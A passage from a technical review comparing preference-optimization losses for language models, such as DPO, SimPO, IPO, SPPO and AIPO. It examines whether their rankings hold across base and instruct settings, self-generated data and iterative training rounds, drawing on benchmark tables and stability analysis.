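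On Mistral, the GSM8K ranking partly reverses between the Base and Instruct settings, with DPO moving from last to first and ORPO from first to fourth. But the Base scores range from 21.8% to 42.2%, while the Instruct scores range only from 35.3% to 40.3%, all below the starting model's 40.5%. The Instruct ranking therefore mostly reflects how much each loss weakened a skill that the training data did not target.

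The responses, the labeller and the starting model all change between the Base and Instruct settings. The starting model may matter most. Before any preference training, the Llama model scored 6.2% on AlpacaEval 2 in the Base setting and 26.0% in the Instruct setting, and Meng and colleagues did not know whether the released models had already been through preference training. It is encouraging that the AlpacaEval 2 order stayed the same despite all three changes. The reversals on Arena-Hard are harder to interpret, because any of the three could have caused them.

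A loss component can also help in one setting and hurt in another. When Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO on Mistral, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 15.1% to 21.0% in the Base setting but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% in the Instruct setting. They attribute the difference to a strong length bias in the UltraFeedback pairs (Base) that the self-generated pairs (Instruct) lacked.

### A better judge for the same model

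Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama Instruct experiment using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to rank the generated responses. The starting model stayed the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the reward model.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
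| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 30.5% | 36.6% |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 38.1% | 25.8% | 28.2% |

Every method improved, but by very different amounts. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO gained 11.2 points and KTO only 1.0, so KTO fell behind ORPO. Tau between the rankings under the two labellers is 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.4 on Arena-Hard, where IPO moved from third to nearly tied with SimPO for first.

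Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and better data make the differences between algorithms less pronounced. That holds for the leading losses on some measures, such as raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where DPO and SimPO both reached 47.5%. But across these five losses, the gap between the best and worst length-controlled win rates grew from 16.2 to 19.6 points, and SimPO's lead over DPO grew from 4.4 to 5.5. SimPO's scale factor also rose from 2.5 to 10 and its margin from 1.4 to 3, so some of its gain may come from tuning. With Gemma 2 9B and the same judge, SimPO scored 72.4% to DPO's 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2, but only 59.1% to DPO's 58.9% on Arena-Hard.

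### What each loss takes from a reward model

A reward model such as ArmoRM gives each response a single score, so it always picks the same winner from a given pair, whereas human annotators disagree with each other and with themselves. Pairing the best and worst of several responses also removes most of the close calls. The resulting labels are nearly deterministic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned about this case because, when labels are fully deterministic, no finite reward gap between the two responses minimizes the DPO loss.

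Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 0.2 higher than the rejected one in one pair and 4 higher in another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chosen response would win 55% of the time in the first pair and 98% in the second. DPO uses the same label for both pairs, and its loss keeps pushing the policy to widen the margin between the responses in each. IPO's loss has a finite target margin, but the target is the same for both pairs. KTO labels two responses good and two bad, even if the "bad" response in the first pair is nearly as good as the chosen one.

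Reward-aware losses use the reward model's scores as well as its preference labels. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RPO, a family of losses that NVIDIA first used for its Nemotron-4 340B model. RPO trains the policy until its own reward gap, β(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)), matches the reward model's gap multiplied by a scale factor η. In this framework, DPO is the case where the target gap is infinite, and IPO is the case where it is always 1/2.

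| Loss | Information from the reward model | Target for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Which response is better | No finite gap |
| IPO | Which response is better | β(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)) = 1/2 |
| RPO | Size of the lead | β(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)) = η(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) |
| REBEL | Size of the lead | β(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)) = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) |
| QRPO | Rank of a single response | βh(y) = q(y) − β log Z |

REBEL (2024) fits the reward gap by minimising a squared error. RPO can do the same or use a cross-entropy loss, which compares the win probabilities implied by the reward gap and the policy's gap. With cross-entropy, the update for a pair is proportional to σ(η(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))) − σ(β(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))). It is zero when the scaled gaps match and reverses if the policy's gap is too large. With η at 1, training on the first pair above would stop at a gap of 0.2.

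QRPO (Quantile Reward Policy Optimization) does not need pairs at all. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replaced the raw score with q(y), the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. A response that beats 80% of them gets 0.8. For responses from the reference model, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, so the sum that DPO had to cancel now has an exact value:

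Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

The policy can then learn from each response separately. Matrenok and colleagues estimated q from one to three reference responses per prompt for chat and 20 for programming, so the target is only approximate.

None of these losses corrects the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a certain style, a policy trained with any of them learns to produce it, and the change looks like progress when the same reward model is used for evaluation. Converting scores to labels can also bring back a bias that the scores had reduced. Matrenok and colleagues found a length bias after training with DPO and SimPO, which use labels, but much less of it with REBEL and QRPO, which use scores, although all four used ArmoRM as the reward model.

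### Do the scores help?

Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran a test that should favour losses that use a reward model's scores. They sampled responses from their fine-tuned Llama 3 models and paired the highest-scoring response with a random one. They used the same reward model to label the data and judge the results, so the scores were correct by definition. The table shows win rates against the starting model on 1,024 new prompts.

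| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, cross-entropy | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO, squared error | 63.3% | 72.1% |

Exact scores gave RPO no visible advantage over DPO. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained each 8B model three times, and the 95% intervals of the top three losses overlap. The way a loss uses the scores mattered more, since the two versions of RPO differ by about 6 points at both sizes. DPO and SimPO beat KTO, as they usually do in chat experiments on fixed data. But the researchers did not also train these models on an existing dataset, so their results don't show whether the ranking would have been the same there.

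On programming problems, scores may be more useful. Matrenok and colleagues had a Llama 8B model write 20 solutions to each LeetCode problem and scored each solution by the share of test cases it passed. On new problems, that share rose from 20.9% before training to 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO, 26.1% with REBEL and 22.3% with SimPO. QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is suggestive but not conclusive, because the reported standard deviations are 1.0 points for QRPO and 1.4 points for DPO. REBEL did worse than DPO even though it learned from the difference in score between two responses, while DPO learned only from which one was better.

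### Four losses with the same starting models

The chat experiments by Matrenok and colleagues are a better test of rank transfer because the starting model did not change. The researchers trained each model with four losses, first on the responses in a dataset and then on its own responses to the same prompts. For each loss and data source, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and beta, or of learning rate and scale factor for SimPO. The two datasets were UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air. The Magpie-Air responses come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than either of the two being trained.

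The table gives the average ArmoRM reward on test prompts, multiplied by 1,000. The first number in each cell is for dataset responses, and the second is for the best and worst of six self-generated responses.

| Loss | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 138.1 → 148.4 | 145.2 → 149.1 | 178.3 → 182.0 |
| SimPO | 139.2 → 145.0 | 152.8 → 153.9 | 165.4 → 170.4 |
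| REBEL | 138.4 → 139.7 | 147.8 → 148.7 | 173.4 → 171.9 |
| QRPO | 142.4 → 146.9 | 146.6 → 150.8 | 178.2 → 175.7 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

With Mistral on UltraFeedback, DPO moves from last to first when training switches from the dataset's responses to self-generated ones. Part of the reason is that the source of the labels changed only for DPO and SimPO. On the dataset responses, these two used UltraFeedback's original labels, while REBEL and QRPO already used ArmoRM scores. On self-generated data, DPO and SimPO were also trained on labels from ArmoRM, the same reward model used for evaluation.

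That imbalance cannot explain why DPO overtook SimPO, because both losses used the same labels. Repeated evaluations varied by only 0.1 to 0.3, far less than DPO's final lead of 3.4. But Matrenok and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so it is unknown how much results vary between training runs. The lead also disappears with a different judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the best Mistral models trained with DPO, SimPO and QRPO on self-generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts each scored 38.8%.

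On Magpie-Air, where ArmoRM had also labelled the existing pairs, the order of the four losses on Mistral stayed the same. This suggests that a change of labeller causes some of the reordering elsewhere. It isn't the only cause, because the order of DPO and SimPO changed on Llama even with ArmoRM labels throughout. DPO led SimPO by 178.0 to 151.8 in length-controlled reward on the dataset responses, but SimPO led by 175.5 to 170.6 on self-generated ones. SimPO's 151.8 is the score of the untrained model, because none of its training runs on the dataset responses beat that model. After extra fine-tuning on the chosen responses, SimPO trained well on the same data and beat DPO by 197.5 to 190.4. So SimPO's failure seems to come from the mismatch between the data and the model, which the extra fine-tuning can reduce with little compute.

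The choice of pairs can matter as much as who wrote the responses. Matrenok and colleagues compared two datasets built from Magpie-Air prompts, both of which most papers would call self-generated. One paired the best and worst of six responses, and the other paired two random responses. On Mistral, switching to random pairs raised SimPO's reward from 170.4 to 180.7 and lowered QRPO's from 175.7 to 169.5. SimPO moved from last to second, almost level with DPO, and QRPO became last.

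Beta also affects the comparison. In a separate test of QRPO on Llama, self-generated responses worked better at a beta of 0.1, and the stronger model's responses worked better at 0.003. Matrenok and colleagues note that papers tend to report their best results on fixed data with very weak regularisation towards the reference model, while large post-training pipelines use stronger regularisation.

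### When a model's own responses are worse

A model that writes poor responses may learn little from comparing them. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on either the UltraFeedback responses or the models' own, with PairRM labelling both sets. They used DPO and SLiC-HF on each set, with the same starting model, prompts and benchmark, so the results test whether the ranking of the two methods transfers. SLiC-HF is an older loss that stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses once the chosen one leads by a fixed margin, and it adds a fine-tuning term. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

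| Starting model | Before training | DPO, dataset | DPO, own | SLiC-HF, dataset | SLiC-HF, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 17.7% | 15.3% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

With DPO, Llama gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on the dataset. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from the dataset. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved when trained on the dataset but got worse when trained on their own responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 5.4% to 7.2% with the dataset and to 4.9% with its own responses. Pythia-6.9B got worse with both.

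The ranking of DPO and SLiC-HF reverses on both Llama and Zephyr, but in opposite directions. On Llama, SLiC-HF leads by 1.2 points with the dataset, and DPO leads by 3.0 with the model's own responses. On Zephyr, DPO leads by 3.0 points with the dataset, and SLiC-HF leads by 1.6 with the model's own responses. DPO's score changes more than SLiC-HF's in both cases, rising on Llama and falling on Zephyr. These appear to be single runs, and the smaller leads are well within the usual noise, so neither reversal is certain. But the results don't support the idea that self-generated data always favour the same loss.

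Sun, Li and colleagues explain the difference between models by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has not yet learned what good responses look like and benefits from diverse data. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write good responses and benefits from high-quality ones. To find a model's stage, they use PairRM to compare its responses with those in the dataset. If the model wins more than half of the comparisons, it is in the second stage. Llama won 62%, Zephyr 40%, Qwen 35%, Phi-2 23% and Pythia 22%, and the stages assigned from these results correctly predicted the better data source for each model.

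A second pass of DPO mostly fits this account. After training on the dataset, Zephyr won 66% of comparisons, and a second pass on its own responses raised its score from 20.8% to 33.3%, while more training on the dataset raised it only to 23.8%. But after a first pass on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, and the dataset was still better for the second pass. SLiC-HF failed by much more. After a pass on the dataset and then one on its own responses, Llama reached 40.6% with DPO but fell to 12.7% with SLiC-HF.

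Sun, Li and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama, which were better but less diverse than the dataset's. In the first pass, Zephyr scored 13.5% with Llama's responses and 13.7% with its own. When the first pass used the dataset and the second used Llama's responses, Zephyr scored 29.3%, compared with 23.8% when the second pass used more of the dataset and 33.3% when it used Zephyr's own responses. Much of the apparent effect of self-generated data may therefore come from the quality and diversity of the responses, which another model's responses can also have.

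### Simulating fresh data by reweighting

If a mismatch between the data and the model causes the problem, giving less weight to responses the model is unlikely to write might help without any new sampling. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by two weights, one for each response. Each weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current model gives to the response's tokens, adjusted so that a typical response from the model itself gets a weight near 1. A response that the model would hardly ever write gets a much lower weight.

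The table compares length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for WPO (Weighted Preference Optimization) and DPO, each trained on UltraFeedback and on a hybrid dataset. For each hybrid prompt, the starting model wrote five responses and GPT-4 Turbo wrote one, and GPT-4 Turbo scored all six. The win rates are averaged over five training seeds.

| Loss | Mistral, fixed | Mistral, hybrid | Llama 3, fixed | Llama 3, hybrid |
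|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.6% | 37.9% | 28.2% | 44.2% |
| WPO | 24.4% | 42.0% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| WPO's lead | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

WPO stays ahead in every setting, so this ranking transfers. Because WPO corrects for stale data, its lead should shrink when most of the data are fresh. On Llama it shrinks by 4 points, more than the variation between seeds would explain. On Mistral it doesn't shrink, so the correction probably does something else as well.

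The weights can also change the order of other losses. On the fixed data with Mistral, they raised IPO from 25.0% to 29.4% and KTO from 14.9% to 21.1%, but SimPO only from 21.5% to 21.9%. DPO was slightly behind SimPO without the weights and 2.5 points ahead with them. But Zhou and colleagues took the unweighted SimPO and KTO scores from models that other teams had released, so differences in training may explain part of the gains for those two losses.

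WPO also has a theoretical problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a true correction would divide a response's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that wrote it. Leaving out the division, as WPO does, is valid only if the original model gave every response the same probability. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments. This is weak evidence that WPO works by imitating fresh data, because it may help just by reducing the influence of unusual pairs.

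With WPO as the loss, Zhou and colleagues found the same split between models that Sun, Li and colleagues found with DPO. Llama did better with its own responses, and Mistral did slightly better with the dataset. The hybrid data beat both. Weighting pairs by only the rejected response worked about as well as using both weights, while weighting by only the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. It seems to matter more that the model would write the rejected response than that it would write the chosen one, which may be why a chosen response from a stronger model can still improve the data.

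## Does the order hold over several rounds of self-generated data?

Iterative training generates and labels new responses in every round, as Meta did over several rounds of DPO for Llama 3. Small differences between losses can grow, because the loss used in one round affects the responses the model generates for the next. In one well-documented comparison, models trained with three different losses score almost the same at first and end 8.5 points apart, in the same order. In another team's experiments, however, the loss that ranked last in that comparison beats the other two.

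### Three losses over three rounds

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, which treats alignment as a game between policies. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. This goal still makes sense when preferences are circular, a pattern that a single reward score cannot represent.

In each round, the current policy writes five responses to every prompt, and PairRM estimates each response's average win rate p(y) against the set. SPPO then minimises

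(h(y) − (p(y) − 1/2)/β)²

where h(y) is measured against the previous round's policy. Responses that win more than half of their comparisons become more likely, and the others less likely. Each response has its own target, so SPPO is a pointwise loss, unlike DPO and IPO.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds with each of the three losses. Each round used a different third of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by average response lengths in characters. The starting model scored 17.1% with an average length of 1,676.

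| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% / 1,855 | 26.9% / 2,019 | 28.5% / 2,163 |
| DPO | 23.8% / 1,723 | 24.2% / 2,028 | 22.3% / 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% / 1,693 | 21.1% / 2,660 | 20.1% / 2,760 |

The first round is a single pass over self-generated pairs, so the table compares that setting directly with iterative training. The order is the same in every round, but the first-round gaps are small enough to be noise. After that round alone, the choice of loss would have seemed to hardly matter. By the third round, SPPO leads DPO by 6.2 points, which is hard to explain by chance. SPPO ranks first even though it is a pointwise loss, and pointwise losses did worse than pairwise ones in the tuned experiments on fixed data. Those experiments did not include SPPO, though.

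Other measures give different orders. On GSM8K, IPO beat DPO by 3.4 points after the first round and by about 5 after the third, when DPO had fallen almost 10 points below the starting model. When PairRM judged the models against each other, IPO beat DPO in every round and overtook SPPO in the last. Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM prefers long answers and that IPO exploited this. They also used PairRM's win rates to choose the settings for all three losses, which could have favoured IPO models that wrote long answers.

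The DPO baseline is uncertain too. Snorkel AI had already trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO, using the same division of prompts and labeller. That model scored 26.4%, 4.1 points more than the third-round DPO model in the table, and its answers averaged 2,736 characters. The gap between these two iterative DPO models is larger than the gap between DPO and IPO. Wu and colleagues' text also gives an IPO score of 25.45%, which doesn't match their table and would put IPO ahead of their own DPO runs.

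SPPO's lead doesn't seem to depend on precise win rates. SPPO still reached 28.3% in the third round when p(y) was estimated from only the two responses in each pair, and its responses averaged only 1,961 characters.

### IPO under another name

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed INPO, which also comes from game theory, in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. Its loss is IPO's squared error with a reference model that mixes the previous round's policy (weighted two thirds) and the starting model (one third). In one experiment, they removed the starting model from the mixture. This left exactly the IPO loss with the previous policy as reference, although they don't call it that.

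The table shows final scores on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard. The first two columns come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two from *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025), which introduced ONPO. ONPO fits the squared loss to each round's pairs twice, using the result of the first fit as the reference for the second.

| Loss | Llama 3 SFT | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 SFT, ONPO study |
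|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 / 29.6 | 35.4 / 37.1 | 32.0 / 22.2 | 28.3 / 31.9 |
| SPPO | 32.8 / 29.2 | 39.2 / 37.9 | 33.1 / 24.5 | 38.5 / 32.9 |
| INPO without the starting model | 41.6 / 36.5 | – | – | – |
| INPO | 42.6 / 37.8 | 41.8 / 42.5 | 35.3 / 25.3 | 44.2 / 37.0 |
| ONPO | – | – | 42.8 / 29.7 | 48.6 / 36.4 |

The order of DPO, SPPO and INPO on AlpacaEval 2 is the same in all four columns. On Arena-Hard, it changes only in the first column, where DPO leads SPPO by 0.4 points. SPPO also beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 here, so that result has support from outside the team that invented SPPO.

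IPO is much less consistent. In the first column it beats DPO by 13.1 points and SPPO by 8.8, yet it came last in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. The two experiments used different starting models and different labellers. Zhang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter preference model, while Wu and colleagues used PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. IPO's answers grew by more than half with PairRM, so a labeller less easily swayed by length could matter a great deal. But nobody has changed only the labeller, so this explanation is untested.

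Tuning is another possible reason. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of INPO's main setting but followed the published implementations of DPO and SPPO, which may have put those two at a disadvantage. Both studies report only final scores, so they don't show whether the rankings changed between rounds.

The chat ranking does not extend to mathematics either. On GSM8K, the three losses in the first column scored between 80.8% and 81.3%, with DPO highest. With Mistral, the starting model scored 49.5%, compared with 49.9% for SPPO, 47.8% for ONPO, 46.3% for INPO and 45.7% for DPO.

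Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and SelfCite add little to this comparison. DNO has a distinct loss in theory, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its practical version uses the DPO loss. SelfCite, a method for teaching models to cite their sources, used SimPO for several rounds with no other loss for comparison. Its results can show whether extra rounds help SimPO, but not how SimPO ranks against other methods.

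### Similar pairs and longer answers

The lengths in the first table rise with every round. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, traced part of this growth to training on the model's own responses. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with one pass of DPO and changed one part of the preference data at a time. Replacing UltraFeedback's labels with PairRM's barely changed the average length, from 1,664 to 1,623 characters. Replacing the responses with the model's own then raised it by 35%, to 2,198.

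They also compared the two kinds of pairs. Log-probabilities closer to zero mean that the starting model finds a response more likely.

| Source of the pair | Similarity of the two responses | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.64 | −361.5 | −461.1 |
| The model itself | 0.86 | −107.8 | −110.4 |

The self-generated responses are much more alike, and the model assigns them almost equal probability. Shen and colleagues suspect that the reward model can't rank such pairs accurately, that DPO still trains the model to separate them, and that the resulting updates make answers longer and less informative. With the same total amount of data, they got better results from more rounds with fewer pairs each, but the length problem was worse than in a single pass.

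Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, provide evidence for the first part of this explanation. They found that PairRM often gives one response an extreme win rate even when the two are nearly identical in meaning. Their version of SPPO moves the target win rate towards 50% as similarity rises. If PairRM gives a response a 95% win rate but its similarity to the alternative is 0.9, the target becomes

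0.5 + (1 − 0.9) × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.545

A second term pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. On Llama 3, correcting the targets alone raised the third-round score from 44.8% to 46.2%, and adding the second term raised it to 47.5%.

Their results also show why one round can be misleading. On AlpacaEval 2, using the same judge as the original SPPO results, SPPO led S-SPPO by 0.4 points on Llama 3 and 0.5 on Mistral after the first round, but S-SPPO led by 2.2 and 2.3 after the third. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the first-round differences are within the noise and another judge already preferred S-SPPO on Llama in that round. It is better evidence that a difference can take several rounds to appear. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also describe a "severe performance collapse" in SPPO on Arena-Hard, but SPPO's score fell only from 31.0% to 29.8%, while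 its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising.

The remedy proposed by Shen and colleagues changes the DPO loss instead. Write g for log(π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)), the reference model's existing preference for the chosen response. Their modified loss is

−log σ(β(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − αg))

with α between 0.02 and 0.07 in their experiments. When the reference model already favours the chosen response, the loss demands a larger lead, and when it favours the rejected one, a smaller lead. Solving for the ideal policy as in DPO gives

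π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1+α) · exp(r(y)/β)

The exponent above 1 favours responses to which the reference model already assigns high probability. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so the exponent acts partly as a length penalty. The full AIPO loss adds a fine-tuning term on the chosen response, which limits how far that response's probability falls.

Shen and colleagues compared AIPO with DPO and SimPO over several rounds on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, after tuning each loss. SimPO's scores rose quickly, but its answers became much longer than the other methods' answers despite its length normalisation. AIPO did best at equal lengths. SimPO's place in the ranking therefore depends on how much extra length a developer will accept.

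AIPO also scored higher than SPPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3, at 46.2% against 38.8%, and its answers were shorter on average (1,977 characters against 2,066). On Arena-Hard, however, SPPO scored 34.0% and AIPO 33.8%, even though Shen and colleagues chose the AIPO round with the best Arena-Hard score. Their pipeline also generates new prompts, so the loss is not the only difference between the two methods.

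### How refreshing the reference weakens the pull

In most of these experiments, each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model. Under the same Bradley-Terry reward, T ideal DPO rounds at a given β then produce the same policy as one round at β/T, because each round adds another r(y)/β to the log-probability of y before normalisation. For example, if β is 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, one round multiplies the odds in its favour by e², or about 7, and three rounds multiply them by e⁶, or about 400. A three-round run would need a β of 0.3 to reach the same policy as one round at 0.1. If the reference is frozen instead, every round has the same target policy, and the extra rounds only supply fresher data.

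Mixed references such as INPO's fall in between. Let ρ be the weight of the previous policy in the mixture, with the remainder on the starting model. For a fixed reward, T rounds then multiply r(y)/β by

1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1) = (1 − ρ^T)/(1 − ρ)

With INPO's ρ of 2/3, this factor is 1 after one round and 2.1 after three, and it never exceeds 3. With a fully refreshed reference, it grows without limit. Keeping the starting model in the mixture improved INPO's scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.1 to 1.3 on Arena-Hard, depending on the labeller. These gains are small, but they were measured after only three rounds, when the factor is still 2.1 with the mixture and 3 with a fully refreshed reference.

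The same beta can regularise different losses by different amounts. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, an ideal DPO round multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(log(0.6/0.4)/0.1), or about 58. If A and B are the only responses, IPO uses the difference between their win rates, which is 0.1, and multiplies the odds by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. IPO therefore needs about four rounds, with the reference refreshed each time, to shift the odds as far as DPO does in one. A comparison that gives both losses the same beta and the same number of rounds partly measures how far each has moved the policy.

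Real training rarely reaches these optima. Wu and colleagues used the equivalent of a beta of 0.001 for SPPO, so a response with an 80% win rate has a target of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.001 = 300 for h(y). But Shen and colleagues measured an average log-probability of about −108 for Mistral responses. Since a log-probability cannot exceed zero, such a response could gain at most about 108. How far the model moves therefore depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps.

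Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model to update between rounds, so its target margin between the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses stays the same. This difference alone could make their ranking depend on the number of rounds.

### Cycles and collapse

The reward in the DPO calculation stays fixed, but IPO and SPPO depend on win rates, which change as the opponent changes. Chen, He and colleagues studied what happens to IPO over many rounds. Its ideal update is

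π_{t+1}(y) ∝ R_t(y) · exp(w_t(y)/β)

where R_t is the reference model for that round and w_t(y) is the average win rate of y against responses from the round's data source. The reference is a mixture with weight ρ on the current policy, as above. A share λ of the data comes from the current policy, and the rest comes from a fixed source.

In an example with three responses, the starting model gives A a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20%. The reference follows the policy completely (ρ = 1), all the data are self-generated (λ = 1), and beta is 0.1. In the cyclic case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. In the ordered case, A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time.

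| Round | Cyclic: A / B / C | Ordered: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% / 30% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 20% |
| 1 | 58% / 11% / 31% | 78% / 17% / 4% |
| 2 | 19% / 3% / 79% | 92% / 7% / 1% |
| 3 | 1% / 12% / 87% | 97% / 3% / under 1% |
| 4 | under 1% / 71% / 29% | 99% / 1% / under 1% |

In the cyclic case, A leads early, but its lead favors C, which beats A. Once C dominates, B takes the lead because it beats C. The quality of the final model therefore depends on when training happens to stop.

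In the ordered case, A's win rate is always 10 points above B's and 20 above C's, whatever the current policy is. Each round multiplies the odds of A over B by e, until A has 99% of the probability even though judges prefer B to A 40% of the time. This is the collapse that Chen, He and colleagues prove for strongly transitive preferences, in which the responses have a consistent order and, among any three, the best beats the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. In this example, A's probability would stay at 78% with a frozen reference, and would approach but never exceed 92% with ρ at one half.

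They prove that the policy settles down from any starting point if

ρ + λN/(2β) < 1

where N measures how far the win probabilities are from even. It is the largest singular value of the matrix of win probabilities after subtracting one half from each entry. For the cycle above, N is 0.52. With only self-generated data, the condition requires a beta above 0.26 for a frozen reference and above 0.52 when ρ is one half. A fully refreshed reference never satisfies it. The condition is cautious, since with a frozen reference that gives all three responses equal probability, this cycle is sure to produce lasting oscillations only for betas below about 0.17.

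A developer can therefore stabilise training with a larger β, more data from a fixed source, or a reference that stays closer to the starting model. The larger λ/(β(1 − ρ)) is, the closer the final policy comes to collapsing to a single response.

Chen, He and colleagues tested the theory on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated on several qualities. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they chose one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. Filtering left 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with strongly transitive ones. They ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each set. Oscillations in the cyclic sets grew on average as ρ or λ/β rose, and policies in the transitive sets moved towards a single response.

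These are simulations of the formula, with no language model involved, and they run for 3,000 rounds, far more than the three common in practice. Still, cycles occur in only about 2% of the sets, even though judging each pair by a different quality makes them easier to produce, so collapse looks like the more common danger. Collapse may also make the problem of similar pairs worse, because a model that concentrates on a few responses gives the labeller less variety in the next round.

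### When the reference model inherits mistakes

The theory assumes that preferences are measured without error. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested what happens when some labels are wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds of DPO on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations, using the policy from each round as the reference for the next. They labelled the responses with a reward model, then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

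| Labels swapped | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Without added noise, DPO improved in every round, so refreshing the reference model did no visible harm over three rounds. With 10% of labels swapped, DPO peaked in the second round and then dropped by 1.8 points. That drop is small for a test with 1,000 prompts, but other measures fell more clearly. On UltraFeedback prompts, which the model had not trained on, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that enter the reference model and carry over into the next round.

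The proposed remedy, TPMM-DPO, builds each new reference by averaging the weights of all earlier models, including the starting one. It learns from the preference data how much each model should count, and an extra term keeps any one model from dominating. At 10% noise, a simple average reached 63.7% in the third round, while the learned average reached 68.4%. Like INPO's mixed reference, this keeps some influence from earlier models, which is also the direction implied by the stability condition.

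Even without added noise, the merged reference beat ordinary DPO by 6.9 points in the third round, so correcting label errors can't be its only benefit. Both methods use the same DPO loss and start from the same reference, so their first-round models are identical. The difference comes entirely from how they update the reference afterwards, so a one-round test could not have detected it.

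## Does the order hold in fully online training?

The most direct way to test whether rankings transfer is to train with the same losses twice, once on fixed responses and once on responses the current model generates during training. Two experiments come close to this design. In one, DPO, SLiC and IPO keep their order when training moves online, but their final results are nearly equal. In the other, DPO stays ahead of KTO, while GRPO moves from last place offline to a tie with DPO online on length-controlled win rate. Larger comparisons of online methods show that the judge, the task and the handling of the reference model can each change which method ranks first.

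### Three losses with an AI annotator

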